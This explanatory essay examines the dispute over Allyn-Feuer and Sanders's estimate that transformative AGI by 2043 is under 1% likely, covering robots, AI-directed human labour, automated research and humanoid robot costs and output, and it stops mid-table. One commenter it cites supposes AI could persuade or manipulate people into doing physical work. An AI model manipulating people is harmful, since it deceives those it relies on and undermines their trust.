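# Does transformative AI have to wait for robots? The dispute over Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of less than 1% by 2043

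## What did the essay estimate, and why does it include robots?

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is an essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders on how soon artificial intelligence could do nearly all human work. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose name for AI that can do the full range of tasks a person can. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten events they thought had to happen first, gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. One of the ten events is the invention and mass production of cheap, capable robot bodies. Critics have objected to including it, arguing that AI could transform the world without robots, and to multiplying long lists of probabilities.

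Much of the dispute is over what counts as the arrival of transformative AI. Forecasters often use the term for AI whose effect on the world is as large as that of the Industrial Revolution, whatever tasks it can do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast something more demanding, which they called transformative AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less and is deployed at scale. They set this standard well above "merely massive progress in AI". Superhuman AI that costs too much to replace workers would not meet it, and neither would cheap AI that is good at only some jobs.

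### The contest

Both authors worked in AI. Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics and was a director of AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders trained as an applied physicist, consulted for semiconductor companies, and then became a research engineer at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He had also placed well in several forecasting tournaments.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the essay for a competition that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, launched in March 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays on either the probability that AGI arrives by January 1, 2043, or the probability that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe through loss of control over an AGI, given that one exists by 2070. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose the first question.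 The contest defined AGI as something like AI that developers can quickly and cheaply train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" for roughly what a human would cost or less.

Open Philanthropy applied that definition loosely. In the rules, it called AGI a "notoriously thorny concept" and welcomed essays about related ideas, including transformative AI, because it was mainly interested in the threat from advanced systems. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders kept to the strict wording. The judges, who were Open Philanthropy staff, put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%, so the essay's estimate of 0.4% was about one twenty-fifth of the most sceptical judge's.

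The essay did not win a prize, although people sometimes say that it did. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 submissions and named six winning entries, and this one is not among them. Open Philanthropy's record of the awards, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, lists the same six. David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, which did win, has a confusingly similar title. The judges were open to doubts about early dates, since they gave a first prize to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect such AI within 30 years. Readers should not infer much from the result, because Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

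Most of the argument about the essay took place on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, where Sanders posted it on June 6, 2023. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, an index of entries to the competition, lists 92 comments under the post.

### How ten steps come to 0.4%

The method rests on conditional probability, which is the probability of one event on the assumption that certain others have happened. Suppose that a company has a 50% chance of getting a permit for a new factory and that, with the permit in hand, it has an 80% chance of opening the factory next year. The chance that it gets the permit and opens the factory is 80% of 50%, or 40%. Mathematicians call the rule behind this sum the chain rule:

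P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

The last term has to be the conditional probability. The company cannot open without a permit, so its overall 40% chance of opening next year already accounts for the risk of a refusal. Multiplying that 40% by the 50% chance of a permit would count the risk twice and give 20%, half the right answer.

The rule works for any number of events, provided that each probability assumes all the earlier events have succeeded. The events do not have to be independent. If success at one makes success at the next more likely, the forecaster raises the next probability to reflect that. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders present their ten steps this way, giving each a probability of success by 2043 that assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

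| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| The cost of running an AGI falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and produce them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
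| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% | 1.06% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The unrounded product is 0.3996%. Most of the pessimism comes from the first five rows, which cover technology and production. They alone bring the estimate down to about 1%, so it would still be that low if war, pestilence, depression, regulation and AI-caused delay were all ruled out.

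Much of the doubt in the rows about software comes from the deadline. Sanders put algorithms at 60%, which left a 40% chance of reaching 2043 without methods that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. The row on learning speed covers what happens after the invention. If developers build the first AGI in 2038, it has only four years or so to learn almost every job. Some of that learning depends on slow and expensive contact with the physical world, as the makers of self-driving cars had found.

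The lowest figure in the table, 16%, is the estimated probability that one worker's worth of AI will cost $25 an hour or less to run by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second. They allowed for a wide range on either side, since an early AGI might need far less computing than a brain or far more, and averaged over that range to get the 16%.

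In the essay, a derailment is an event that delays transformative AGI past 2043, even if it doesn't prevent it permanently. The war that most worried the authors was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC made the most advanced AI chips; they thought losing its factories would set the field back several years. They put the risk of a severe depression at about 0.5% a year, or about 10% over two decades. They also gave a 95% chance that no depression would derail AGI, which implies that about half of severe depressions would delay it past 2043.

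Some of the conditional figures are much higher than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's unconditional estimates would have been. For example, they gave the expansion of chip and power production 46% only because they assumed the rows above it had already come true, so that capable AI exists at an affordable price and investors have every reason to build.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, though they expected stunning progress within twenty years. Their estimate for 2100 was 41%, about a hundred times higher. Sanders guessed 3% for 2053, "without much thought", and explained that ten more years would help a great deal with building chip factories, making algorithms efficient, gathering training data and recovering from setbacks. He also considered the likelihood of AGI by 2043 "much, much higher" than that of transformative AGI. His doubts were about price,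 breadth and scale, and about how quickly all three could be achieved together.

### Why the list includes robots

The estimate includes robots because Open Philanthropy's definition, though it does not mention bodies, covers "nearly all" work, which implies physical work too, and because of how Allyn-Feuer and Sanders interpreted human cost. They set the cost ceiling at $25 an hour because about 90% of workers earn less. That ceiling is lenient, since an AI that cost $24 an hour would meet it and would still cost more than most of the people whose work it did.

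The argument for including robots uses the same wage figure. A bodiless AI that costs close to $25 an hour saves money only for employers who pay more than that. Only the best-paid tenth of workers earn that much, and few of their jobs are purely electronic. Surgeons and airline pilots in rich countries, for example, earn well over $25 an hour but have to be there in person. The jobs that such an AI could take over are a small part of the world's work, far short of nearly all of it.

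This reasoning is strongest when AI costs about as much as the ceiling allows. If computing became so cheap that an AI cost $2 an hour, it could also take over clerical work that pays $10, and a larger share of jobs would be open to AI without a body. But much low-paid work is farming, building, cleaning and caring for people, and AI would still need robots to do it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then worked out how cheap a robot body would have to be. They supposed that it lasts for 20,000 hours of work and that $10 an hour is an acceptable price for its use:

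20,000 hours × $10 an hour = $200,000

Twenty thousand hours is ten years of full-time employment at 2,000 hours a year, or a little over two years of labour around the clock. A body costing the full $200,000 would take up $10 of a $25 hourly budget over that time, leaving $15 for computing, electricity and repairs. Under the row on running costs alone, computing could use nearly the whole $25.

Numbers are a separate difficulty, because a few thousand excellent robots would not change the labour market. For their measure of scale the authors took 800 billion hours of robot labour a year, which is what 400 million people supply if each works 2,000 hours. At 20,000 hours per body, the wear and tear comes to

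800 billion hours ÷ 20,000 hours = 40 million bodies a year

Factories would have to build 40 million robots a year to replace worn-out ones. About 91 million would have to be in service at any one time if they ran day and night, or 400 million if they worked human hours. At $200,000 each, the replacements would cost $8 trillion a year, which is the same $10 an hour multiplied by 800 billion hours.

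Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw reason for optimism about price. Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, cost $75,000 in 2023, and Tesla hoped to sell its humanoid robot, Optimus, for $20,000. Both figures are far below $200,000, but they are weak evidence because Spot cannot do most of what people do with their hands, and Optimus was not yet for sale.

They settled on 60%. This estimate assumes that the earlier steps in the table have succeeded, so an affordable AI with the skill to do human jobs already exists. It covers only whether engineers can invent robot bodies good enough for most physical work, and whether manufacturers can then produce tens of millions of them by 2043. Sanders did not think existing hardware was close. He pointed out that a human body repairs itself, lasts for decades, has a rich set of sensors and uses very little energy. Given those demands,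 60% is fairly hopeful, and it is far from the lowest estimate in the table.

There is a complication in how the authors worded it. In full, the title of the step adds "or robot bodies are not necessary", which gives it two ways of coming true. Its probability should then be the chance that good robots are available, plus the chance that they are not available and turn out not to matter:

P(step) = P(robots) + P(no robots) × P(bodies unnecessary, given no robots)

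If robots get 60% and the last term gets 25%, a figure used purely for illustration, the step would get 60% + 40% × 25%, or 70%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 60% only on the availability of robots, which in effect gives the alternative no weight. They left it to readers who think robots are unnecessary to assign 100% instead.

Removing the robot requirement and keeping the other nine figures means dividing the product by 0.6, which raises the estimate from 0.4% to 0.67%, still below 1%. To raise it much further, a critic would also have to change other rows of the table or replace transformative AGI with a different target.

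## Does AI need robots to transform the world?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that AI without bodies might change the world much less than people expect. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they imagined a human-level AGI that costs $25 an hour to run but exists only in data centres. They wrote that it could take over the few well-paid jobs that are purely electronic and some driving of heavy machinery, but they did not expect it to give everyone a digital helper. People can already hire a personal assistant, who can also run errands, for $25 an hour or less, and most can't afford to or don't bother.

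The comparison with assistants depends on price. A helper that costs a few cents an hour would suit millions of people who could never afford a human one. One commenter on the EA Forum pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, already wrote text for much less than a person paid $25 an hour.

Other readers objected to the robot requirement itself. They argued that AI could have people do the physical work, that the contest was about danger rather than jobs, or that AI could do the research that produces the robots.

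### Hiring human hands

A commenter who mostly liked the essay's ten-step framework thought that "robotics doesn't matter so much" because AI could have people do physical work, probably cheaply and easily. It could post paid tasks online, as companies do on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, or persuade or manipulate people into helping.

Sanders agreed that AGI could have great influence in this way, but he denied that hiring someone to do a job automates the job. He thought it "a little silly" to say that AI had automated all human work if the chief executive was an AGI and everyone else still had to go to the office.

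He is right under the essay's definition. A building firm with an AI manager still needs bricklayers and still pays their wages. The supply of workers is also limited, since an AI can direct existing workers better but can't create more of them. The reply is less convincing against the looser definition of transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, because nearly everyone still went to work during that change.

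By 2026 people had begun to test whether AI could hire anyone. The best-known attempt is RentAHuman, a website that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched that February. They built it so that AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could hire people for work in the physical world. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers.

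RentAHuman attracted far more publicity than work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 public listings on February 20. About a third had been posted through software rather than the ordinary web pages, though a person may have been in charge of the software. Workers could do more than 90% of the tasks remotely, so most did not require anyone to be in a particular place. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no assigned worker. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing.

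A larger sample from May 31 also shows few AI employers. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 task listings, 778 from RentAHuman and one from two rival sites combined. Of these, 48.5% required some action in the physical world. Only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, under 20 displayed names, while 676 came from human requesters. Requesters had already cancelled 404 listings.

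The labels are unreliable. In February almost every listing on the site was labeled human, including all 99 that had come in through software channels, so 72 may be too low a count. But YeckehZaare warned that an agent label doesn't prove that an AI acted independently. Rentahuman says its live deployments include an AI-managed laundromat and jobs in which people record household chores to train robots. These are the company's claims about its own product, and there is little evidence in the listings that such work is common.

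Better evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that lets AI agents run small businesses as an experiment. Fortune (2026) reported that when the company's café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, all without help. Andon Labs also opened a shop in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

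People still did the physical work, and Andon Labs was their legal employer and guaranteed their pay. Luna gave one employee warnings and extra training for months, and recommended dismissal only after it was reminded of its own rules. Humans at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

So AI agents can recruit and direct people, at least on a small scale and with a company's backing. This supports the commenter's point about influence. It also fits Sanders's distinction almost exactly, because the agents took over much of the manager's job while the baristas and shop workers kept theirs.

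### What the contest was asking

Another commenter argued that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had forecast the wrong thing. Open Philanthropy had written that its real interest was "the potential existential threat posed by advanced AI systems". The commenter took this to include any AI that posed a severe threat of wiping out humanity or permanently disempowering it. A superhuman AI might pose that threat even if it cost thousands of dollars an hour and had no body. The essay's steps on running costs and robots would then be unnecessary, and removing them would raise its estimate to about 4%.

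Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the dangers of AI into single strikes and mass labour. In a single strike, a superintelligent AI attacks humanity with something like an engineered virus or a swarm of microscopic robots. They agreed that cost and versatility don't matter in that case, since the AI needs to succeed only once and designing such a weapon is not an ordinary job. They thought Open Philanthropy was worried about mass labour, in which AI threatens civilisation by doing enormous amounts of useful work. That requires AI at scale, so they counted only systems that companies would have deployed widely by 2043.

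Their reading fits the wording of the definition, which requires AI to do "nearly all" valuable tasks at human cost or less. It explains much less well what worried Open Philanthropy, whose sentence about existential threat does not exclude single strikes. The estimate of 0.4% is therefore a poor guide to how likely dangerous AI is by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set aside the scenarios in which expensive AI without a body would be dangerous enough, but they did not claim that these were unlikely. Sanders called it "a scary, scary thing" to create entities that might become more powerful than humanity.

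AI could advance a great deal by 2043 without meeting Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's standard. Their examples include self-driving vehicles that have automated every driving job, and AGIs as intelligent as people that advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers but need very large amounts of computing power. Even robots that could do most human labour would not count if they cost more than low-paid workers.

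Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, thought this made the target uninformative. Some of the essay's probabilities made more sense to him if they meant that there would probably be some task AI couldn't do. He asked readers to imagine AIs making the same mistake about people, by correctly listing tasks that humans can't do and then wrongly concluding that human economies must grow slowly. He thought the total economic effect was what mattered. He partly blamed Open Philanthropy for asking the question in that form, and said he preferred to forecast transformative AI.

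Sanders accepted much of this. He said that he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities under a looser definition, such as AI as smart as humans or AI that more than doubled world output. He didn't say how much higher.

A comment by Sanders on someone else's forecast suggests that he would have been more cautious than most about the speed of change even under a different definition of transformative AGI. One of that forecast's tests was a year in which world output exceeded 130% of its previous peak. Sanders thought the first AGI would quite likely be very expensive and very uneven, better than people at some things and worse at others. Such a system might need years or decades of self-improvement before it could produce growth like that.

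### Letting AI invent the robots

Christiano's main objection also concerns speed. He argued that AI could get round the difficulty of physical work by automating research and development, including research on AI and robots. People learn to do research after about twenty years of experience. He estimated that AI systems run about ten times faster than people, and that developers could speed up most of the environments used in hardware and software research by at least as much. Even if AI learned no more efficiently than a person, it could become a competent researcher in about two years, without a body. It could then work on better AI and on automating physical labour.

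Christiano doubted that physical tasks were extraordinarily hard to automate, but concluded that if they were, research would become "the dominant path to AGI". Every argument that physical work is hard to automate should increase that path's share of the probability. But such difficulty makes the direct route less likely without making the research route more likely, so the argument raises the forecast only if automated research is fairly likely to work soon in its own right.

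Sanders had trouble imagining how an AI could learn to be a superb swimming instructor by practising on children, but he suggested that it might first become excellent at AI research, then at many other tasks, and then apply what it had learned to teaching swimming. He also said that the essay's later probabilities were already based on the assumption that early AGI would speed things up. He and Christiano agreed that their biggest difference was over how fast AI would improve itself.

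He argued that progress would be slower because research needs more than labour. If AI did half the work at OpenAI, which he guessed had 400 employees, those 400 people could do the work of 800. He thought that would be useful but not path-breaking, because the company would soon run into whatever AI still did badly. He also thought an AGI that cost as much as a human worker would change little at first, since AI companies could already hire millions more clever people and don't. In his view, the companies are limited by how much they are willing to spend. He admitted that this was an oversimplification, partly because developers can copy and improve an AGI in ways they can't with a person.

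A commenter objected that an AGI could work day and night and so do three or four times as much as an employee. Sanders replied that even a fourfold gain in labour might not be dramatic if AI research is an even mix of labour and capital, which here mostly means computing power. He gave no formula, but economists usually write an even mix like this:

research output = √capital × √labour

With the same capital, four times the labour gives twice the output (√4), and a hundred times the labour gives ten times the output (√100). Sanders's reply is therefore good against a modest increase in labour but weaker against an enormous one, which cheap copying of AI might bring. But the copies and their experiments both need chips, so a company could not multiply its researchers indefinitely without buying more capital.

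His rough guess of 3% for transformative AGI by 2053 shows how far apart he and Christiano were. It was an answer to a commenter who had asked whether expensive AGI, once it existed, wouldn't solve the remaining problems within ten years or so. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2043. If AGI in that case had an even chance of leading to transformative AGI by 2053, the probability for 2053 would have to be at least 15%. A total of 3% allows at most a 10% chance:

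3% ÷ 30% = 10%

The exact figure deserves little weight, but someone who expects automated research to produce cheap robots within a decade can't accept any estimate close to it.

According to figures OpenAI has since published, its agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautioned that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decided what needed doing. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

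These reports somewhat support Christiano's argument. OpenAI says AI is taking over parts of research without robots, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The same reports don't refute Sanders's main point. Three days of output measures work done, and a laboratory that does three times as much work doesn't necessarily make discoveries three times as fast. OpenAI also does almost all of its research on computers. Robotics involves plenty of computer work too, since much of the difficulty lies in control software, but engineers also have to find out how long a mechanical hand lasts before it breaks. Christiano's assumption that most hardware research could run ten times faster remains untested.

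Faster research can also prompt efforts to restrain it. Kahn reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the acceleration by calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected the odds of regulation to rise steeply once AGI existed, and they counted regulatory delay as a derailment.

Even with a finished design for a good robot, companies would still have to build the factories to make it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 to show how slowly industry can respond to a very large reward. In 2021 the shortage cut car production by about 11 million vehicles and cost carmakers an estimated $210 billion in revenue. Chipmakers knew how to make the chips, but they took about three years to catch up because new plants and the tools inside them take years to build. Allyn-Feuer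 and Sanders also noted that Tesla needed 13 years to get from its first sports car to a million cars a year. Both cases predate capable AI, which might shorten the planning and debugging but would do less to speed up the construction of plants and machinery.

If AI does automate remote work first, simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much could change before robots arrive. Suppose that a third of all work is remote, that AI takes over the whole of it at almost no cost, and that the displaced workers move into physical jobs. If the economy needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, total output rises by half:

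1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

If half of all work were remote, output would double, which is roughly the looser standard that Sanders mentioned. The gain would be larger if firms could substitute cheap mental work for physical work, and smaller if people were slow to change jobs. Either way, physical labour would become the scarce input, and the rewards for building a good robot would be immense. Investors would have a strong reason to pay for robot factories, although the chip shortage suggests that money alone wouldn't get them built quickly.

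An AI's ability to hire people also matters more here than it did as a separate objection, because an AI that wanted robot factories could have people build them, as people build every factory now. It would need those workers only until the robots were ready, so the plan could work even though, as Sanders points out, hiring a worker doesn't automate the job.

Automated research is therefore the only one of the three objections that applies to the forecast itself. Anyone who expects it to move quickly from software to factories should think transformative AGI by 2043 more likely than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did, even on their own strict definition. The arguments about human hands and existential threat are objections only to the definition. Someone could fully accept both and still believe that 0.4% was about right for AI that can do nearly all human work.

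## How do today's robots compare with what the essay required?

Paul Christiano complained that he couldn't tell how good a robot Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind when they put the probability of cheap, capable robots at 60%. He thought the body required "depends completely on the quality of your AI". Powerful AI could transform the world with existing bodies, while weak AI would need bodies far better than a person's. AI of middling ability could manage even if humanoid robots cost millions of dollars each.

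Sanders thought that existing robots could not do most human jobs even if human-level AI controlled them. As evidence, he wrote that plenty of people around the world would be happy to operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet companies don't hire them.

Christiano replied that by "powerful" he had meant AI more capable than a human. He had assumed that human-level AI would need cheap, human-like bodies. That assumption is hard to reconcile with robots that cost millions. A $1 million body that lasts 20,000 hours costs $50 an hour, twice the essay's limit for body and computing together. But his reply leaves the two men fairly close on the robot step, which assumes affordable AI of about human level.

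### The evidence from remote control

Teleoperation is a good test of a robot's body because the operator supplies human-level intelligence. If a skilled person can't do a job through a robot, a human-level AI probably can't do it through the same robot. The rarity of teleoperation is weaker evidence that robot bodies are inadequate, because employers have to pay for the robot as well as the operator, and rules that keep moving machinery away from people apply even when a person is controlling it.

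The connection also causes difficulties. In *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), experts found blood vessels faster when they held the probe themselves, because they could stop it as soon as the vessel came into view. *DexDirect* (2026) reports that a delay in the robot's response made it hard to press and release a key quickly. An AI running inside the robot would avoid most of this delay, but it would still have a poor sense of touch if the robot's hands lacked the sensors.

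Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, measured the cost of working through a robot. They compared bare hands with four teleoperation systems on ten household tasks, repeating each task 40 times with each method. Their own system pushes back on the operator's controls when it predicts a mistake. Average times for five of the tasks were:

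| Task | Bare hands | Zhou and colleagues' system | Virtual-reality control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 22 s | 157 s | 234 s |
| Pour water | 12 s | 78 s | 104 s |
| Open three bowls | 14 s | 78 s | 186 s |
| Pick up a spoon | 19 s | 174 s | 328 s |
| Scoop rice | 11 s | 41 s | 74 s |

Across all ten tasks, operators using the best system succeeded almost as often as with bare hands (394 of 400 attempts, against 397), but took about four to nine times as long. With virtual-reality control, they succeeded in only 309. Zhou and colleagues attributed part of the difference to missing force feedback, since operators who couldn't feel contact often hit things hard enough to trigger an emergency stop. All ten tasks were light work, and the arms could lift no more than 3.5 kg.

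Other experiments found smaller gaps. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) had people move eye-surgery instruments by hand and by remote control. On their fourth attempt they took a median of 111 seconds remotely and 37 by hand, and the gap had been shrinking by about 27 seconds with each attempt. In *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025), an expert controlling an Astribot robot took 28% longer than a person on a simple tabletop task and 41% longer on sorting objects into drawers. The system's own developers ran the test, which covered just those two tasks, and beginners were much slower.

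At least some of the slowness comes from the controls. With the new interface in *Flash ALOHA* (2026), both beginners and experienced operators inserted a battery in less than half the time. Sanders's evidence therefore somewhat understates what robot bodies can do.

### Where people drive robots for a living

The cheap operators Sanders imagined exist. Telexistence, a Tokyo start-up, has put shelf-stocking robots in the back rooms of more than 300 Japanese convenience stores since 2022. According to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*, about 60 people in Manila monitor the robots and put on a virtual-reality headset when one drops a can. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* puts their pay at $250 to $315 a month, or under $2 an hour for full-time work.

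Human operators step in only about 4% of the time, and Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* reports that one operator can supervise up to 50 robots. The robots work on their own the rest of the time, which shows that today's robot bodies can do a useful job without human-level AI when the job is narrow enough.

In 2026 the San Francisco start-up Aktoria Robotics began offering similar help to other robot companies. International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026) says Aktoria's operators in the United States, India and Mexico take over when a robot gets stuck or meets an unfamiliar object. The company claims to save customers at least half the cost of employing their own operators, but nobody has independently verified this figure.

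Other operators produce training data. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes one of them, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee because his employer wants recordings that humanoids can learn from. In all these cases the person is there to rescue or teach the robot, so Sanders's observation that companies rarely hire people to do whole jobs through robots still looks right.

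### Price, lifespan and output

Robots have easily met the essay's limit of $200,000 a body. Unitree, one of the largest Chinese makers, published its accounts when it sold shares to the public. Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025 and took in 1.70 billion yuan from all its products. Even if all of that money had come from humanoids, the average would be

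1.70 billion yuan ÷ 5,500 ≈ 309,000 yuan, or about $45,000

Its rival AgiBot took in nearly $300 million in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 per robot. Both companies also rent out robots, so revenue per robot may understate the sale price. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, might cost about $200,000 if it were for sale. AgiBot's sale price could be several times its revenue per robot and still be below that.

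A low price is less useful if the robot wears out quickly, and the assumed life of 20,000 hours is unproven. Unitree sold no more than about 130 humanoids before 2025. A robot delivered on the first day of that year and run nonstop would have worked only about 16,900 hours by early December 2026. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists lifetimes of 4,000 to 10,000 hours for tractors, about 12,000 for long-haul trucks and about 30,000 for computer-controlled milling machines. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warned that robots, as a less mature technology, might not last as long as these machines.

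Output is much further from its target. Research firms disagree about how many humanoids manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026:

- Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, as TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports.
- Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* gives more than 22,000.
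- IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*.

The disagreement hardly matters beside a target of 40 million a year. Counterpoint's latest figure, in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), is just over 16,000 for the third quarter, or about 64,000 a year at that rate:

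40,000,000 ÷ 64,000 = 625

To multiply output 625 times by 2042, the industry would have to grow by about 50% a year for 16 years. It is growing much faster than that now, but from a tiny base. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) gives Omdia's estimate that roughly 13,000 robots were shipped in 2025, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* puts installations at 16,000. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 500,000 robots a year by 2030, more than the 324,000 that steady 50% growth would give.

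Forecasts and company plans are much weaker evidence than deliveries. Infox.ru mentions a Toyota plan to put 400,000 humanoids in its factories, more than ten times as many as all manufacturers shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

The essay also allows other kinds of robot body, including wheeled ones. China made 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the German research institute MERICS, but most industrial robots are fixed machines that do a single task. Even if all of them counted, output would have to rise about 70-fold to meet the essay's requirement.

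### What an hour of robot work costs

Today's humanoids are also far from able to do most manual jobs. MERICS reports that they lack dexterity, and quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, as saying that those in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". Because his company sells humanoids, he has an incentive to overstate their efficiency. Experts quoted in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) doubt that humanoids will deliver the efficiency gains their supporters promise.

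Few humanoids do ordinary work. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and the production of training data, compared with 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. Most of the industrial projects were still trials. Use is a little further along in shops, where the robot maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan have moved their pharmacy robots from a trial into regular service.

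A worked example shows how much efficiency matters. It uses a robot that costs $31,000, the rough AgiBot price based on company figures. The other numbers are assumptions: the robot lasts three years, works 2,000 hours a year (about 23% of the time) and needs $6,200 of maintenance each year, a fifth of its price.

($31,000 + 3 × $6,200) ÷ (3 × 2,000 hours) = $49,600 ÷ 6,000 hours ≈ $8.27 an hour

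This cost excludes electricity, interest and computing. It is already below the $10 an hour that the essay allowed for the body, although the robot works for less than a third of the 20,000 hours. Running the robot for two shifts a day would halve the cost to about $4.13 an hour, if it still lasted three years and needed no extra repairs.

If the robot is half as efficient as a person, however, it needs two hours to do one hour's work, so its body costs $16.53 per hour of human work replaced. The computing also has to run for two hours, so it could cost no more than $4.23 an hour to keep the total under $25, compared with $16.73 if the robot worked as fast as a person.

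The same calculation helps to explain why teleoperation is rare. Add a $2 operator to the $8.27 body and the pair cost $10.27 an hour. The Japanese minimum wage, which Holistic News puts at nearly $2,400 a month, is about $14 an hour for full-time work. The remote pair are cheaper only if they take less than about 1.4 times as long as a local worker:

$14 ÷ $10.27 ≈ 1.36

The expert Astribot driver came close to that on both tasks. The operators in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were so slow that the work would have been too expensive even with free labour, because every extra minute adds to the cost of the robot. So teleoperation can be rare even where the robot can physically do the job. AI that controlled the same robot without the delay and awkward controls might be fast enough to be worth the cost.

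### Is 60% too high or too low?

Factory humanoids are slow partly because their software is clumsy, but the essay's earlier steps assume that researchers have solved that problem. Such AI would also create demand for robot bodies, and robots are already cheap, so 60% looks a little low as the chance of reaching the essay's target of 40 million robots a year.

Doubts about the robots' hands and durability are the main reasons not to assign a much higher probability. Nobody has shown that a $31,000 humanoid can do plumbing or lift patients, even with a person at the controls, or that it can keep working for years. Better hands may also raise the price, though even a sixfold increase would keep it below $200,000.

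But the target is lenient. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose it for a world in which AI does a tenth of human work and needs a body for four-fifths of what it does. For robots to do nearly all physical work, as the definition of transformative AGI seems to require, factories would have to build something like 400 million a year. Output would have to grow by more than 70% a year until 2042, and a 60% chance of reaching that target looks high.

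## Does multiplying ten steps make the answer too low?

Removing the robot step, as Sanders invited sceptics to do, raises the essay's estimate only from 0.4% to 0.67%. Removing a less likely step raises it more. The requirement that an AGI cost less than $25 an hour to run has only a 16% chance of being met, and removing it multiplies the estimate by more than six.

| Change to the ten steps | Result for 2043 |
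|---|---|
| None | 0.40% |
| Robots have a 50% chance of being unnecessary | 0.53% |
| Robots are unnecessary | 0.67% |
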